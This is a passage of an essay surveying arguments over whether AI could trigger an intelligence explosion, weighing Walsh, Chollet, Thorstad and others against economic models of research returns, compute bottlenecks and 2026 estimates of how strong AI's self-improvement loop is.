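The shortage of data would also be worse for a faster mind. Hutter considers an agent that speeds up while its surroundings don't. It can think longer about each observation, but it gets fewer observations per hour of its own time. To a mind running 1,000 times as fast as ours, a one-month experiment would seem to last 83 years. Hutter thinks there might be a limit to how much anyone can do with so little new information.

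### Walsh's arguments

Walsh believes that machines will become more intelligent than people, and in 2016 he expected this within 30 or 40 years. But he doubts that their intelligence would then grow exponentially, for six reasons.

Walsh first argues that faster hardware alone does not produce greater intelligence, since a dog that thought a million times faster still wouldn't play chess. This is a good reason to reject an intelligence explosion that relies only on speed, but it has less force once a machine can do an engineer's job, because a faster engineer gets more engineering done. Walsh adds that human intelligence also depends on years of experience, which faster hardware may not shorten.

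Walsh then asks why the human level should be a tipping point, when it is only one stretch of a spectrum from cockroaches through mice to people. Proponents answer that humans are the only animals able to design intelligent machines. Walsh replies that this assumes what they need to prove, which is that humans are intelligent enough to start the process. If the tipping point lies well above the human level, people would have to bring AI up to it themselves. That would delay a singularity, but would prevent one only if people could not get that far.

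Walsh also argues that being good at a task is different from being good at improving your ability to do it, and he considers this one of the strongest arguments. The neural networks that recognised speech in 2016 did not help design better networks, so human researchers had to do that work. People, too, find it much easier to learn a skill than to get better at learning in general. If machines never became able to improve their own abilities, there would be no intelligence explosion. But the systems Walsh described were narrow, and nobody would expect a speech recogniser to do research. Language models can write and run programs, which is a large part of testing a new learning algorithm, though they may be worse at choosing which algorithm is worth testing.

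His fourth argument is diminishing returns, which Chalmers and McDermott had already discussed. Returns that diminish steeply enough would stop an intelligence explosion, while a milder decline would slow it.

Intelligence may also have limits. Walsh mentions the speed of light and Dunbar's number, an estimate from primate brain sizes that people can maintain only 100 to 250 stable relationships. A limit just above the human level would prevent a singularity. Walsh concedes that there is no reason to think we are close to such a limit, though he sees little reason to think it is far away either. The first claim seems better supported, because the human brain runs on about 20 watts and has to fit through a birth canal, and neither restriction applies to a data centre.

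### Problems that stay hard

Walsh's last argument comes from computational complexity, the study of how quickly the work needed to solve a problem grows as the problem gets bigger. For some problems, the work doubles with each extra item. A computer a million times as fast can then handle only about 20 more items, say 120 instead of 100, because 20 doublings multiply the work by about a million. Other problems are undecidable, which means that no computer can solve them in general, however fast it is.

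The technologist Ramez Naam used similar reasoning against an intelligence explosion. If the difficulty of designing a mind rises with the square of its intelligence, a machine twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design one only √2, or about 1.4, times as intelligent as the team, which is about 70% of the first machine's level. Gwern, in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, replies that the machine could do better than that by copying itself. Naam also assumes a fixed amount of computing power, whereas a successful machine could get more. And improvement doesn't have to go on forever to matter, as long as it stops well above the human level.

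Gwern mainly argues that the discouraging results in complexity theory usually concern exact answers in the worst case, which people rarely need. Finding the shortest route through many cities is a famously hard problem, but by 2007 researchers had found a route through 1,904,711 places that was within 0.05% of the best possible length. Naam's own examples included protein folding, and AlphaFold got around the difficulty by learning from known structures instead of simulating the physics. Complexity theory also ignores constant factors, so we can't use it to predict whether one machine will be a thousand times faster than another on the same problem. Go is extremely hard in the theoretical sense, but computers now play it far better than people.

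Small advantages can also bring large rewards. Gwern compares Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the strongest human chess player ever, with the best program of 2016. Their ratings imply that, ignoring draws, the program would win about 94% of single games but 99.8% of five-game matches. This suggests that a slightly more capable machine could dominate a market or a war. The comparison is weaker evidence about discovery, because being slightly better than other researchers is not enough to cure a disease.

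Complexity doesn't prevent a singularity, but it would make some problems impossible even for a superintelligence. Chaos sets another limit. Small errors in a weather forecast double roughly every two days, so each extra two days of useful forecast would need measurements about twice as accurate, however intelligent the forecaster is.

### Exponential on which scale?

Like Chalmers, Walsh points out that whether intelligence grows exponentially depends on the scale used to measure it. Elo ratings in chess, for example, are logarithmic, so a lead of 400 points multiplies the odds of winning by ten. The table, which again ignores draws, shows an imaginary program that gains 50 points a year on an opponent that never improves.

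| Year | Lead in Elo points | Odds of winning | Share of games won |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 8 | 400 | 10 to 1 | 91% |
| 16 | 800 | 100 to 1 | 99% |
| 24 | 1,200 | 1,000 to 1 | 99.9% |

The same chess program improves linearly by its rating, exponentially by its odds of winning, and more and more slowly by its share of wins. Hutter shows that a change of scale can also produce an infinity. Suppose perfect chess scores 1 and a program scores t at time t, so it becomes perfect at t = 1. On the scale 1/(1 − score), its measured intelligence becomes infinite at that moment. Hutter thinks the original score is the more natural scale here and that there has been no real explosion.

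Hutter prefers a general measure of intelligence that averages an agent's performance over all possible environments, giving more weight to simple ones. Scores run from 0 to 1, so they can't grow exponentially for long, but a tiny gain near the top might still decide which of two agents survives. Nobody knows where humans fall on this scale. Hutter doubts that we are near the top but says he can't rule it out.

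The philosophy paper *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* argues against treating AI's intelligence as a single linear quantity. An AI system could have outstanding general intelligence and still fail at tasks that look easy, and an excellent score on an IQ test would not show that it could do anything else. A proponent of the singularity can avoid most of these difficulties by predicting something measurable, such as how long a research project will take.

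### Intelligence and its surroundings

The AI researcher François Chollet went further in a 2017 essay, *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*, and denied that general intelligence exists. He argued that an octopus's intelligence is specialised for being an octopus, and a human's for being human. A human brain in an octopus's body might not survive more than a few days, and a clever child who grew up alone in the jungle would not become an engineer. In his view, people do much of their thinking with books, computers and one another, so a better brain would achieve little by itself. He cited as evidence that people with exceptionally high IQs do not take over the world. He expected civilisation as a whole to keep improving AI, but without an intelligence explosion.

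Yudkowsky answered almost line by line in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). Chollet had cited the "no free lunch" theorem, which implies that no method beats random guessing on average over all possible problems. Yudkowsky replied that our world doesn't present all possible problems equally often. For example, if a coin has landed heads M times and tails N times, a rule named after Laplace gives the chance of heads on the next toss as

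(M + 1) / (M + N + 2)

Laplace's rule of succession estimates the chance that a coin's next toss will be heads by adding one to the number of heads so far and dividing by the number of tosses plus two. After four heads and no tails, the estimate is 5/6. By the no free lunch theorem, the rule is no better than guessing when averaged over every possible sequence of tosses. But in a world where some coins are biased, its estimates gradually approach any coin's actual chance of heads, which makes it more general than a rule for one particular coin. Human intelligence is likewise more general than an octopus's, even if neither is completely general. Aaronson, who considers the theorem trivial, also objected to Chollet's use of it.

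Yudkowsky replied to the point about high IQs that all human brains have nearly the same design, so differences between people reveal little about what a very different mind could do. The failure of the cleverest chimpanzees to build rockets did not show that humans would never reach the Moon. But this comparison also supports Chollet, because people had much the same brains 50,000 years ago and needed almost all the time since then to accumulate the knowledge and tools for a Moon landing. An AI would at least not have to acquire that knowledge from scratch, because its developers can train it on what people have already written.

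Yudkowsky's favourite example was AlphaGo Zero, a program that surpassed centuries of human Go in three days by playing against itself. He saw no strong reason why a general AI couldn't surpass human science in a similar way. But AlphaGo Zero was given the exact rules of Go and played nearly five million games in that time, each in effect an experiment that needed only computation. Biologists don't have a complete set of rules for a cell, so a program can't practise on a perfect simulation of one.

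Windows on Theory's *on the impossiblity of intelligence explosion* (2017) takes a position between the two. It agrees with Chollet that intelligence alone rarely explains why some individuals changed history, but argues that a simulated population of average people would speed up discovery if it were large and fast enough. The speed-up would depend on how much of the work is thinking.

### A project that is nine-tenths thought

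The computer architect Gene Amdahl pointed out in 1967 that the slow parts of a job limit the benefit of speeding up the rest. If a share p of the work becomes s times faster, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Suppose a research project takes 1,000 days, of which 900 are thinking and 100 are experiments. If the thinking becomes 1,000 times faster, it takes 0.9 days, but the experiments still take 100. The project is then about ten times faster, at 100.9 days, and making the thinking instant would save only another 0.9 days.

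| Share of the work that is thought | Speed-up if thought is 10 times faster | If thought is 1,000 times faster | If thought is instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 91 | 100 |
| 99.9% | 9.9 | 500 | 1,000 |

Moderna's Covid vaccine is a real example. The company settled on the design in January 2020, two days after scientists in China published the virus's genome, although the design drew on years of earlier research. US regulators authorised the vaccine in December, after manufacturing and trials. A superintelligence that designed the same vaccine instantly would have saved two days out of eleven months.

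The law limits a singularity less than it may appear to. *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) reports that people who expect superintelligence soon predict a century of technological progress in a decade, which would be a tenfold speed-up across all of science and technology. If 90% is the right share, proponents could be correct about the ten years after the AI arrives even if Kelly is correct about the day after.

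However, nobody has measured what share of research would not speed up with faster thinking, and it must differ greatly between fields. Yudkowsky guessed that AI researchers whose brains ran 1,000 times as fast might make progress only 50 times as fast. By Amdahl's formula, that means about 2% of the work would not speed up. He also guessed that computers 1,000 times as fast would speed up the same research at most fivefold. But if the shares are fixed and everything except thought makes up only 2% of the work, faster computers could not bring a gain anywhere near fivefold. Yudkowsky seems to assume that the shares can change, and he says the fast researchers would choose smaller experiments that need less computing power.

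### Fewer experiments and faster laboratories

*Think Twice* (2013), a long reply to Kelly, makes that assumption explicit. It argues that better thinkers could run experiments faster, on a smaller scale and in parallel, and could choose more useful ones. They might learn from ten experiments what would take less intelligent people a thousand.

That ratio is possible in some cases. Suppose a chemist knows that exactly one of 1,000 compounds kills a certain bacterium. She may need 999 tests if she tests them one at a time, but only ten if she tests mixtures. Ten yes-or-no results can form 1,024 different patterns, so she can put each compound into a different combination of mixtures and identify the one that works from the pattern of results. She can run all ten tests on the same day. But nine results can form only 512 patterns, so no intelligence could guarantee an answer with nine tests.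 The method fails if the compounds interfere with one another, and she would have to experiment to find out whether they do.

Better choices could raise the limit that Amdahl's law sets on the speed-up. If the 100 days of experiments in the imaginary project fell to 20, the whole project would take 20.9 days, 48 times as fast as at the start. Laboratories can also do far more at once than they used to. *Think Twice* describes a robotic system that tests 1,536 compounds in a single cycle, using 23 billionths of a litre of each.

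Its other examples are less convincing. In one study, half the participants recognised Napoleon in a picture of only 42 pixels, which *Think Twice* takes as a sign that breakthroughs may need less information than we expect. But the participants had already seen many pictures of Napoleon, so most of the information came from earlier experience. *Think Twice* also estimates that innovation went three or four times faster during the Second World War and lists radar and jet aircraft among the results, but engineers had started work on both before the war.

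Parallel experiments don't help when a single result takes a long time. A drug company can test a treatment for ageing on a million volunteers at once, but it still has to wait years to see whether they live longer. Researchers could look for an early sign in the blood instead, but first they would have to show that the sign predicts a longer life, which requires at least one long study. Faster laboratories also take time to build, and today's factories would have to make the first ones.

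### How quickly people would use the results

New technology also has to spread before it changes much. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will transform the economy over decades, as electricity did. Factory owners gained little from replacing a big steam engine with a big electric motor. The large gains came when they rebuilt their factories around many small motors and reorganised the work. In fields such as medicine, where mistakes can kill, caution and regulation slow adoption further. Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguished trying AI from relying on it. About 40% of US adults used generative AI in August 2024, but they used it for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

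Scott Alexander and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, replied later in 2025 that people were adopting AI quickly even in medicine and law. The two sides were partly talking about different things, because a doctor can start asking a chatbot questions long before her hospital reorganises around AI. Comparisons with electricity may also mislead if AI becomes able to run a whole business, because a new company could then start with AI workers and would have no old factory to rebuild.

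Williams sympathises with sceptics like Narayanan but thinks their arguments show, at most, that proponents are wrong about speed and scale. This is particularly true of the argument from slow adoption. An AI company can use its own systems for research without waiting for hospitals or factories to buy them, so Narayanan and Kapoor's case counts more against a rapid transformation of the economy than against an intelligence explosion in software.

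### Proofs and experiments

Thinkism comes closest to being true in mathematics. Mathematicians rarely need laboratories, and a program such as Lean can check every step of a proof written in its formal language. AI has improved at mathematics much faster than many good forecasters expected. In a 2022 tournament that Williams cites, forecasters with excellent records gave AI a 2.3% chance of a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI systems achieved one in July 2025.

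Williams reports two far more important results from 2026, both on Millennium Prize problems, the seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each. An AI system produced a computer-checked proof that "appears to have solved" one of them. In November, a mathematician at Anthropic announced a proof of another, the Riemann hypothesis, after working with the company's AI, Claude. Williams writes that others have already independently verified the Riemann proof.

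Both results need some caution. Lean can confirm that a conclusion follows, but people have to check that the formal version matches the original problem. Williams was writing in the week of the Riemann announcement, when other mathematicians had had little time to study the proof. The Clay institute waits at least two years after publication before it awards a prize. If the results hold up, they will be very strong evidence that machines can make first-rank discoveries by thought alone, though a human mathematician took part in the Riemann work.

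Results from laboratories have been more modest. OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported in February 2026 that the AI model GPT-5, directing an automated laboratory, had tested more than 36,000 reaction mixtures and cut the cost of producing a protein by about 40%. This is the kind of fast, parallel experiment that *Think Twice* describes, but the companies reported the result themselves, and it covers only one protein. Insilico Medicine says that AI helped it go from choosing a target to a candidate drug for a lung disease in about 18 months. The trial it published several years later, in 2025, had encouraging results, but it had 71 patients and lasted 12 weeks, which is too small to establish that the drug works.

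Laboratory claims are also harder to check. In 2023 a team at Berkeley reported that a robotic laboratory had made 41 new materials in 17 days. Chemists who re-examined the data concluded that the laboratory had made no new materials, partly because the software had misread X-ray measurements and mistaken known compounds for new ones.

AI research falls somewhere between mathematics and biology. Researchers can test an idea for a better algorithm on a small model within hours, but they may need weeks and thousands of chips to find out whether it works on a large one.

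## Whether research gets harder faster than machines improve

Good assumed that a better machine would design a better successor, but the successor may also be harder to design. If AI systems become twice as good at research but the next improvement takes three times as much work, progress slows down. If the next improvement takes only one and a half times as much work, progress speeds up. Most of the evidence about which case is more realistic comes from human research on chips and software.

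### Thorstad's five reasons

Thorstad accepts for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, he disputes the claim that growth would then keep accelerating until machines were far more intelligent than humans.

Thorstad starts with the burden of proof. In one of Bostrom's models, machine intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. Thorstad thinks such claims need extraordinary evidence, because many things grow fast for a while and then stop. Proponents can answer that software efficiency has already grown very fast for years. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that better algorithms cut the training needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, by a factor of about 700 in seven years. That is more than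 nine doublings of efficiency, though it doesn't mean that AI became 700 times as intelligent.

Thorstad's second reason is that good ideas get harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond where nobody puts the fish back, so the easy ones go first. A billion inflation-adjusted dollars of drug research led to more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s, but fewer than one by the 2000s. Stricter safety rules explain part of that fall, and software researchers don't face them. But Thorstad finds the same pattern in farming and computer chips, and he argues that smarter researchers wouldn't replenish the supply of easy ideas. Most proponents agree, but reply that AI would also add researchers at an enormous rate, so the growing difficulty of finding ideas can't settle the matter by itself.

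The next two objections are bottlenecks and physical limits, which are good reasons to doubt an intelligence explosion that depends on new chips. Amdahl's law implies that a single step that doesn't speed up can hold back the whole process. Better hardware needs mines, power stations and chip factories that cost billions of dollars, and the smallest parts of a transistor are only about ten times as wide as an atom. These constraints matter less for an explosion confined to software, although researchers would still need chips for experiments.

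Finally, Thorstad argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than computing power. He cites a survey of chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil reservoir modelling, in which exponential growth in computing power brought at best linear gains in performance. The number of transistors on the best chips rose 33 million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times as intelligent.

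This last reason is a serious problem for arguments that treat intelligence as a quantity that doubles, but less of a problem for arguments about the number of AI copies. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, and we can count them without measuring their intelligence.

Thorstad has also softened his conclusion. In the 2022 working paper version of *Against the singularity hypothesis*, he called the growth assumptions "implausible" and recommended "very low" confidence in the hypothesis. In the published version, he calls them "undersupported" and recommends "low" confidence. The newer wording fits his arguments better, since they mostly show that proponents have not made their case.

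### What Turing's example can show

Chalmers's main evidence for his proportionality thesis was the contrast between Turing and an average person. Thorstad objects that this is one observation from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. Sceptics can accept that small gains in ability once brought large returns and still expect the returns to shrink later. Thorstad also objects that Chalmers shifts from intelligence to design ability. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but unable to design a computer. It is also not obvious that Turing's machines had any design ability, which they would need to produce the next generation of machines.

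These objections succeed against the example, but they don't show that the proportionality thesis is false. To test the thesis, we need to know how the difficulty of research changes over many rounds of improvement, and the history of computer chips provides unusually good data on that.

### Eighteen times the effort for the same growth

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom and three other economists measured research productivity, which they defined as the growth rate of a technology divided by the number of researchers working on it. For chips, they used the growth rate from Moore's law, a doubling every two years, or about 35% a year compounded continuously. That rate stayed roughly constant.

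"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" estimates the number of semiconductor researchers by calculating how many highly skilled workers the companies' research spending could have hired. That number rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, while the number of transistors on a chip kept doubling about every two years. Research productivity therefore fell 18-fold, or by nearly 7% a year. For the US economy as a whole, the same method gives a 41-fold fall since the 1930s.

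The measure is imperfect because chip companies also pay for research that doesn't put more transistors on a chip, such as work on power consumption. But an 18-fold change is too large to dismiss as measurement error.

A sceptic can point out that the industry needed 18 times as many researchers just to keep the same pace, and that no industry can keep multiplying its staff forever. A proponent can reply that chips became about three million times as dense over the 43 years that Moore's law held. That is about 21.5 doublings of density, while the 18-fold increase in research effort is only about four doublings. Density therefore doubled about five times for each doubling of effort.

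Both readings are correct, but they differ over where the researchers come from. People had to train each new chip engineer, so the workforce grew much more slowly than the number of transistors. If a chip with twice as many transistors could have done the work of twice as many engineers, the effective number of engineers would have grown far faster than the difficulty of their work, and Moore's law would have sped up.

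### Bostrom's use of Moore's law

Thorstad also examines Bostrom's reasons for expecting machines to have low recalcitrance, meaning little resistance to improvement. He accepts that more reading and more hardware could improve a machine, but sees no reason to expect them to produce superintelligence. He thinks the idea that a single insight is missing merely restates what Bostrom has to prove.

Thorstad's last objection is to Bostrom's use of history. Bostrom imagines that a system's capacity doubles every 18 months under constant effort, roughly as hardware and software did in the past. This implies that recalcitrance falls as the system improves, so growth becomes hyperbolic once the system improves itself. Thorstad replies that transistor counts don't measure intelligence and that the effort was far from constant. He concludes that recalcitrance has been rising.

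The point about effort is a weaker objection than he thinks. Bloom and his colleagues measured the effort needed for each *doubling*, whereas Bostrom's recalcitrance is the effort needed for each *unit* of improvement. In 2014 the industry was adding about three million times as many transistors per chip each year as in 1971, with 18 times the effort, so the effort per added transistor had fallen by a factor of about 165,000. If intelligence rose in proportion to the number of transistors, Bostrom's formula would still give hyperbolic growth, with k at about 0.8 instead of 1.

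Thorstad's rebuttal therefore depends on his other point, that each doubling of transistors adds only a fixed amount of intelligence. If so, recalcitrance did rise 18-fold, and Bostrom's intelligence explosion doesn't happen.

### The returns parameter

Economists can state the disagreement in one equation. Let A be the efficiency of AI software and S the research effort that goes into improving it. Leaving out a constant,

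growth rate of A = S^λ × A^(−β)

The exponent λ (lambda) describes how much extra researchers help. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.5, progress is only 1.4 times as fast, because the researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent β (beta) describes how quickly further progress gets harder. If β is 1, each doubling of efficiency makes the next one twice as hard.

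While people do the research, S grows only as fast as companies can hire. If AI does all of it on a fixed stock of chips, S grows in proportion to A, because software that is twice as efficient lets the chips run twice as many researchers. Putting A in place of S gives a growth rate of A^(λ−β). This rises with A only if λ is larger than β, so everything depends on the returns parameter:

r = λ/β

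Above 1, progress accelerates. At exactly 1 it is exponential, and below 1 it slows down.

The table assumes that λ is 1 and that the first doubling takes 30 days, close to the one month Forethought uses as an illustration. At r = 1.4, each doubling takes 1.64 times as much work as the one before, but twice as many researchers share it, so it takes 18% less time. At r = 0.7, each doubling takes 2.69 times as much work, so it takes 35% more time even with twice as many researchers.

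| Doubling | Days at r = 0.7 | Days at r = 1.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 30 | 30 |
| 2nd | 40 | 25 |
| 3rd | 54 | 20 |
| 4th | 73 | 17 |
| 5th | 98 | 14 |
| 10th | 435 | 5 |
| First ten together | 1,605 | 144 |

Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times as efficient. That takes less than five months at r = 1.4 and more than four years at r = 0.7. At r = 1.4 the formula gives infinite efficiency on day 167, so some factor it leaves out must intervene by then.

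Even at r = 0.7, the first five doublings happen within ten months and improve the software 32-fold. Forethought thinks this might be comparable to a year of AI progress at the current pace, including gains from new hardware. Showing that r is below 1 therefore rules out a runaway process, but it doesn't rule out a year of major progress.

The speed also doesn't depend on r alone. If λ is 0.5 and r is still 1.4, the first ten doublings take 200 days instead of 144. Extra researchers then help less, but research also gets harder more slowly.

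In Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord points out that a model of this kind describes a "labour explosion", in which AI researchers become more numerous but not more intelligent. He regards the model as something of a lower bound, since the researchers could also work on making themselves more intelligent if that were more productive.

### What researchers have estimated

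If a technology and the research effort behind it both grow at steady rates, r is the technology's growth rate divided by the growth rate of research effort. The chip data above give an r of about 5. Forethought's Davidson has estimated an r of about 7 for computing hardware over a longer period and about 5 for graphics chips. But these figures are for hardware, which needs factories, whereas a software explosion depends on r for software.

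Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho estimated it for several kinds of software in *Estimating Idea Production* (2024). For computer vision, they compared the fall in the computing power needed to train a system to a given standard with the growth in the number of researchers in the field. Forethought reports their central estimates.

| Type of software | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
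| Linear programming (finding the best plan within given limits) | 1.1 |
| Computer vision | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error), data needed | 1.6 |
| Solvers for logical formulas | 3.5 |

Most of the estimates are above 1, but they are imprecise. The range for computer vision is 0.8 to 2.4, and that doesn't account for the possibility that headcount is a poor measure of research effort. None of the programs in the table could do AI research.

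Davidson and his co-author Daniel Eth adjusted the figures for the loop they had in mind. They thought r might be up to twice as high once they included better prompting and fine-tuning (extra training for a particular purpose), and perhaps twice as high again for abilities that efficiency figures don't measure. This gave a range of about 1 to 4, which they lowered to between 0.5 and 2 because the historical gains came while researchers had more computing power every year. The adjustments are reasonable guesses, but they change r by more than the difference between 1.4 and the threshold of 1, so we can't determine from the data alone which side of the threshold we are on.

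Newer figures for language models leave the same uncertainty. Cunningham and colleagues set r at about 1 because, by one estimate, training efficiency triples each year, and research effort has grown at roughly the same rate. They also list other estimates of efficiency growth. The table shows r for each of these, and what it would be if effort only doubled each year.

| Yearly growth in AI training efficiency | r if effort triples | r if effort doubles |
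|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold (small models) | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 2.5-fold (the largest models) | 0.8 | 1.3 |
| 3-fold | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| 3.5-fold | 1.1 | 1.8 |
| 10-fold | 2.1 | 3.3 |

The 10-fold figure covers every stage of training, while the lowest figures cover only the first and longest stage, so the estimates differ partly because they measure different things. The first two rows may weaken the proponents' case. Hans Gundlach and colleagues found that algorithms improved much faster for large models than for small ones, so some of what looks like better software may have needed bigger computers to work at all.

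Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which an AI system's capability equals its training compute multiplied by the quality of its algorithms, but quality adds nothing once it exceeds compute. With 100 units of compute, raising quality from 10 to 100 makes the system ten times as capable, but raising it from 100 to 1,000 has no effect unless compute also increases. They also offer proponents of the singularity a reply. Researchers may have looked for algorithms that suit large computers because their computers kept getting larger, and they might look for a different kind if the supply of compute were fixed.

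### More researchers, the same number of chips

A more basic problem with the simple model is that it counts only researchers as research effort. AI researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that OpenAI used only about 10% of its research computing in 2024 for final training runs and the rest for experiments and other work. If AI multiplied the number of researchers by a thousand but not the number of chips, most of the researchers might spend their time waiting for computing power.

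How much that would matter depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. It is low in a restaurant with one oven, which gains little from a tenth cook, and high in a law firm with one printer, which can gain a lot from a tenth lawyer. Economists estimate it from how buyers respond to prices. If chips become 10% cheaper relative to researchers and companies then use about 10% more chips per researcher, the elasticity is about 1.

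The table shows how much faster research would go with more researchers and no more chips, if both start out equally important.

| Elasticity of substitution | 10 times as many researchers | 1,000 times as many researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 times as fast | 2 times as fast |
| 1 | 3.2 times as fast | 32 times as fast |
| 2.6 | 4.6 times as fast | 330 times as fast |

With an elasticity of 0.5, adding researchers can at most double the pace, however many are added. In the model's terms, λ shrinks towards zero as their number grows, and r shrinks with it.

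Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated the elasticity of substitution between computing and research labor, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Their results depended on how they measured computing. When they counted all research computing alike, the elasticity was about 2.6, which would allow an intelligence explosion. When they instead counted how many experiments on the scale of the leading models that computing could run, it was close to zero, which would rule one out.

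The results differ because the leading models grew so fast. Even with far more computing power than five years earlier, a company might not be able to run many more full-sized experiments. The practical question is whether small experiments are good enough. Data from four companies over ten years can't settle that, and Cunningham and colleagues, whose team includes Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

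Forethought gives several reasons to think that small experiments might be enough. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. More efficient software also reduces the computing power each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more experiments every year. A very large staff of AI researchers could check each design for mistakes, stop failing runs early and study every result in depth.

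These replies make a standstill unlikely, but the second works only for experiments of a fixed size. If researchers have to test each idea on a model as large as the newest one, they will use up the savings as models grow. Forethought concedes that the workarounds might slow progress and that returns might diminish faster once computing power stops growing.

A company can keep buying chips, because better AI can bring in the money to pay for them. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* reports a model with this wider kind of feedback, in which automating 13% of tasks is enough for explosive growth. That figure assumes that slow human tasks never hold back the rest. The article describes such bottlenecks as important and says that companies would have to keep automating new tasks fast enough to offset them. The revenue loop is also limited by how fast construction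 companies and power suppliers can work, so it supports a slower acceleration than the one in the table of doublings.

### How strong the loop was in 2026

Cunningham and colleagues ask a question that they can come closer to answering with present data. They call growth in AI capabilities self-sustaining if it would keep accelerating without any increase in human researchers or computing power. Their condition multiplies three links in the loop:

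(returns to research) × (effect of capability on research effort) × (effect of software on capability) > 1

Each factor gives the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. The first factor is r, which the paper sets at 1. For the third, it uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that Epoch AI calculates from many tests. Judging by past models, doubling training efficiency seems to add about 4.5 points. The paper's formula uses the equivalent figure of 6.5.

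The middle factor is unknown. With the other two fixed, it has to be at least 0.15, so each extra point on the index must raise research effort by about 15%. Over 4.5 points, that compounds to a doubling. This is equivalent to the simple model's requirement that research effort double when software becomes twice as good.

They then roughly estimated the actual figure. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. In a survey, Anthropic's staff reported that AI had made them about four times as productive, and the calculation assumes that the gain was roughly zero at the time of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. At that rate, each doubling of the software would multiply research effort by only about 1.5, so the loop would not sustain itself.

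The fourfold figure is probably too high, as the economists acknowledge, and it measures a person's productivity rather than total research effort. If researchers' work accounts for a third of the effort and computing for the rest, a fourfold gain in their productivity raises the total by only about 60%. The loop would then have to be about five times as strong as it is.

Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, reaches a similar conclusion with the same model. He thinks the loop would have to be roughly five to ten times as strong to sustain itself, let alone run away. He still expects AI to improve faster than almost any other technology, and he notes that forecasters have often underestimated it and that he may be doing so too. Noah Smith, the economics writer who published the essay, is agnostic and doubts that the dispute matters much in practice, because he expects AI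 to be far beyond people in most respects before long either way.

Proponents have two good replies. First, the 9% is an average over a period in which AI's usefulness was rising fast. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last eight of the 16 points, the figure for those points would be about 17%, which is above the threshold. Second, the threshold depends on r. If training efficiency grows tenfold a year, r is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7%, so even the 9% average would be enough. The conclusion that the loop is too weak therefore depends on choosing 3-fold growth over 10-fold, and the evidence for that choice is not strong.

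Cunningham works at METR, a non-profit that tests what AI systems can do. In a note on the paper, METR (2026) calls the calculation "very loose" and a first draft. METR says that none of the evidence for particular bottlenecks is overwhelming and that it can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

### Why a million agents might not help much

The disagreement is partly about what a company gains by running many AI researchers at once. Naam argues that AI research has sharply diminishing returns despite its impressive figures, and that keeping up the pace takes exponentially more resources.

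Suppose, for example, that an agent (an AI system that works on its own) has a 10% chance of solving each problem in the easier half of a set, and no chance of solving the rest. If the attempts are independent, a hundred such agents will solve almost all the easier problems, and another million will add almost nothing.

Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an AI agent to an apple-picking robot that can reach only the low branches. Once it has cleared them, adding more robots of the same height doesn't help. METR found this pattern when it set agents to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that volunteers compete to train as fast as possible. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress roughly levelled off by the time a run had cost a few thousand dollars. People could still find improvements, at an estimated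 $2,500 for each 1% of extra speed.

METR's result is direct evidence that extra agents can add little, though the agents' curve comes from a single run on one task and the agents' ability was fixed. A proponent can reply that the next model will be more capable, and that an intelligence explosion depends on how much each model improves on the last. The result weakens the case for an explosion that relies on running more copies of the same model, but leaves open one that relies on increasingly intelligent models.

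AI might also speed up only some parts of the research. Cunningham and colleagues expect it to help most with tasks where a computer can easily check the result, such as making a program run faster. If two necessary steps each use half of the computing power and AI makes one of them a hundred times as efficient, the whole process becomes only about twice as efficient. They call a burst of progress that ends because other steps haven't improved a "growth spurt". An acceleration could also be limited to abilities that help AI research but do little for medicine or manufacturing. Proponents can answer that a narrow system might discover something with much wider uses, such as a way for AI to learn from far fewer examples.

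### The time each round takes

In the table of doublings, each round at r = 1.4 is shorter than the last, with no lower limit on its length. Training a leading AI system currently takes months.

Ord calls the time for one trip around the loop the generation time. He proves that growth can't reach infinity at a finite date unless this time shrinks towards zero. If each generation takes at least a month, progress remains finite however large the improvements become. He concludes that infinite growth by a finite date is harder to get than the economists' models suggest, and that very fast growth would probably end when nobody could shorten the generation time any further.

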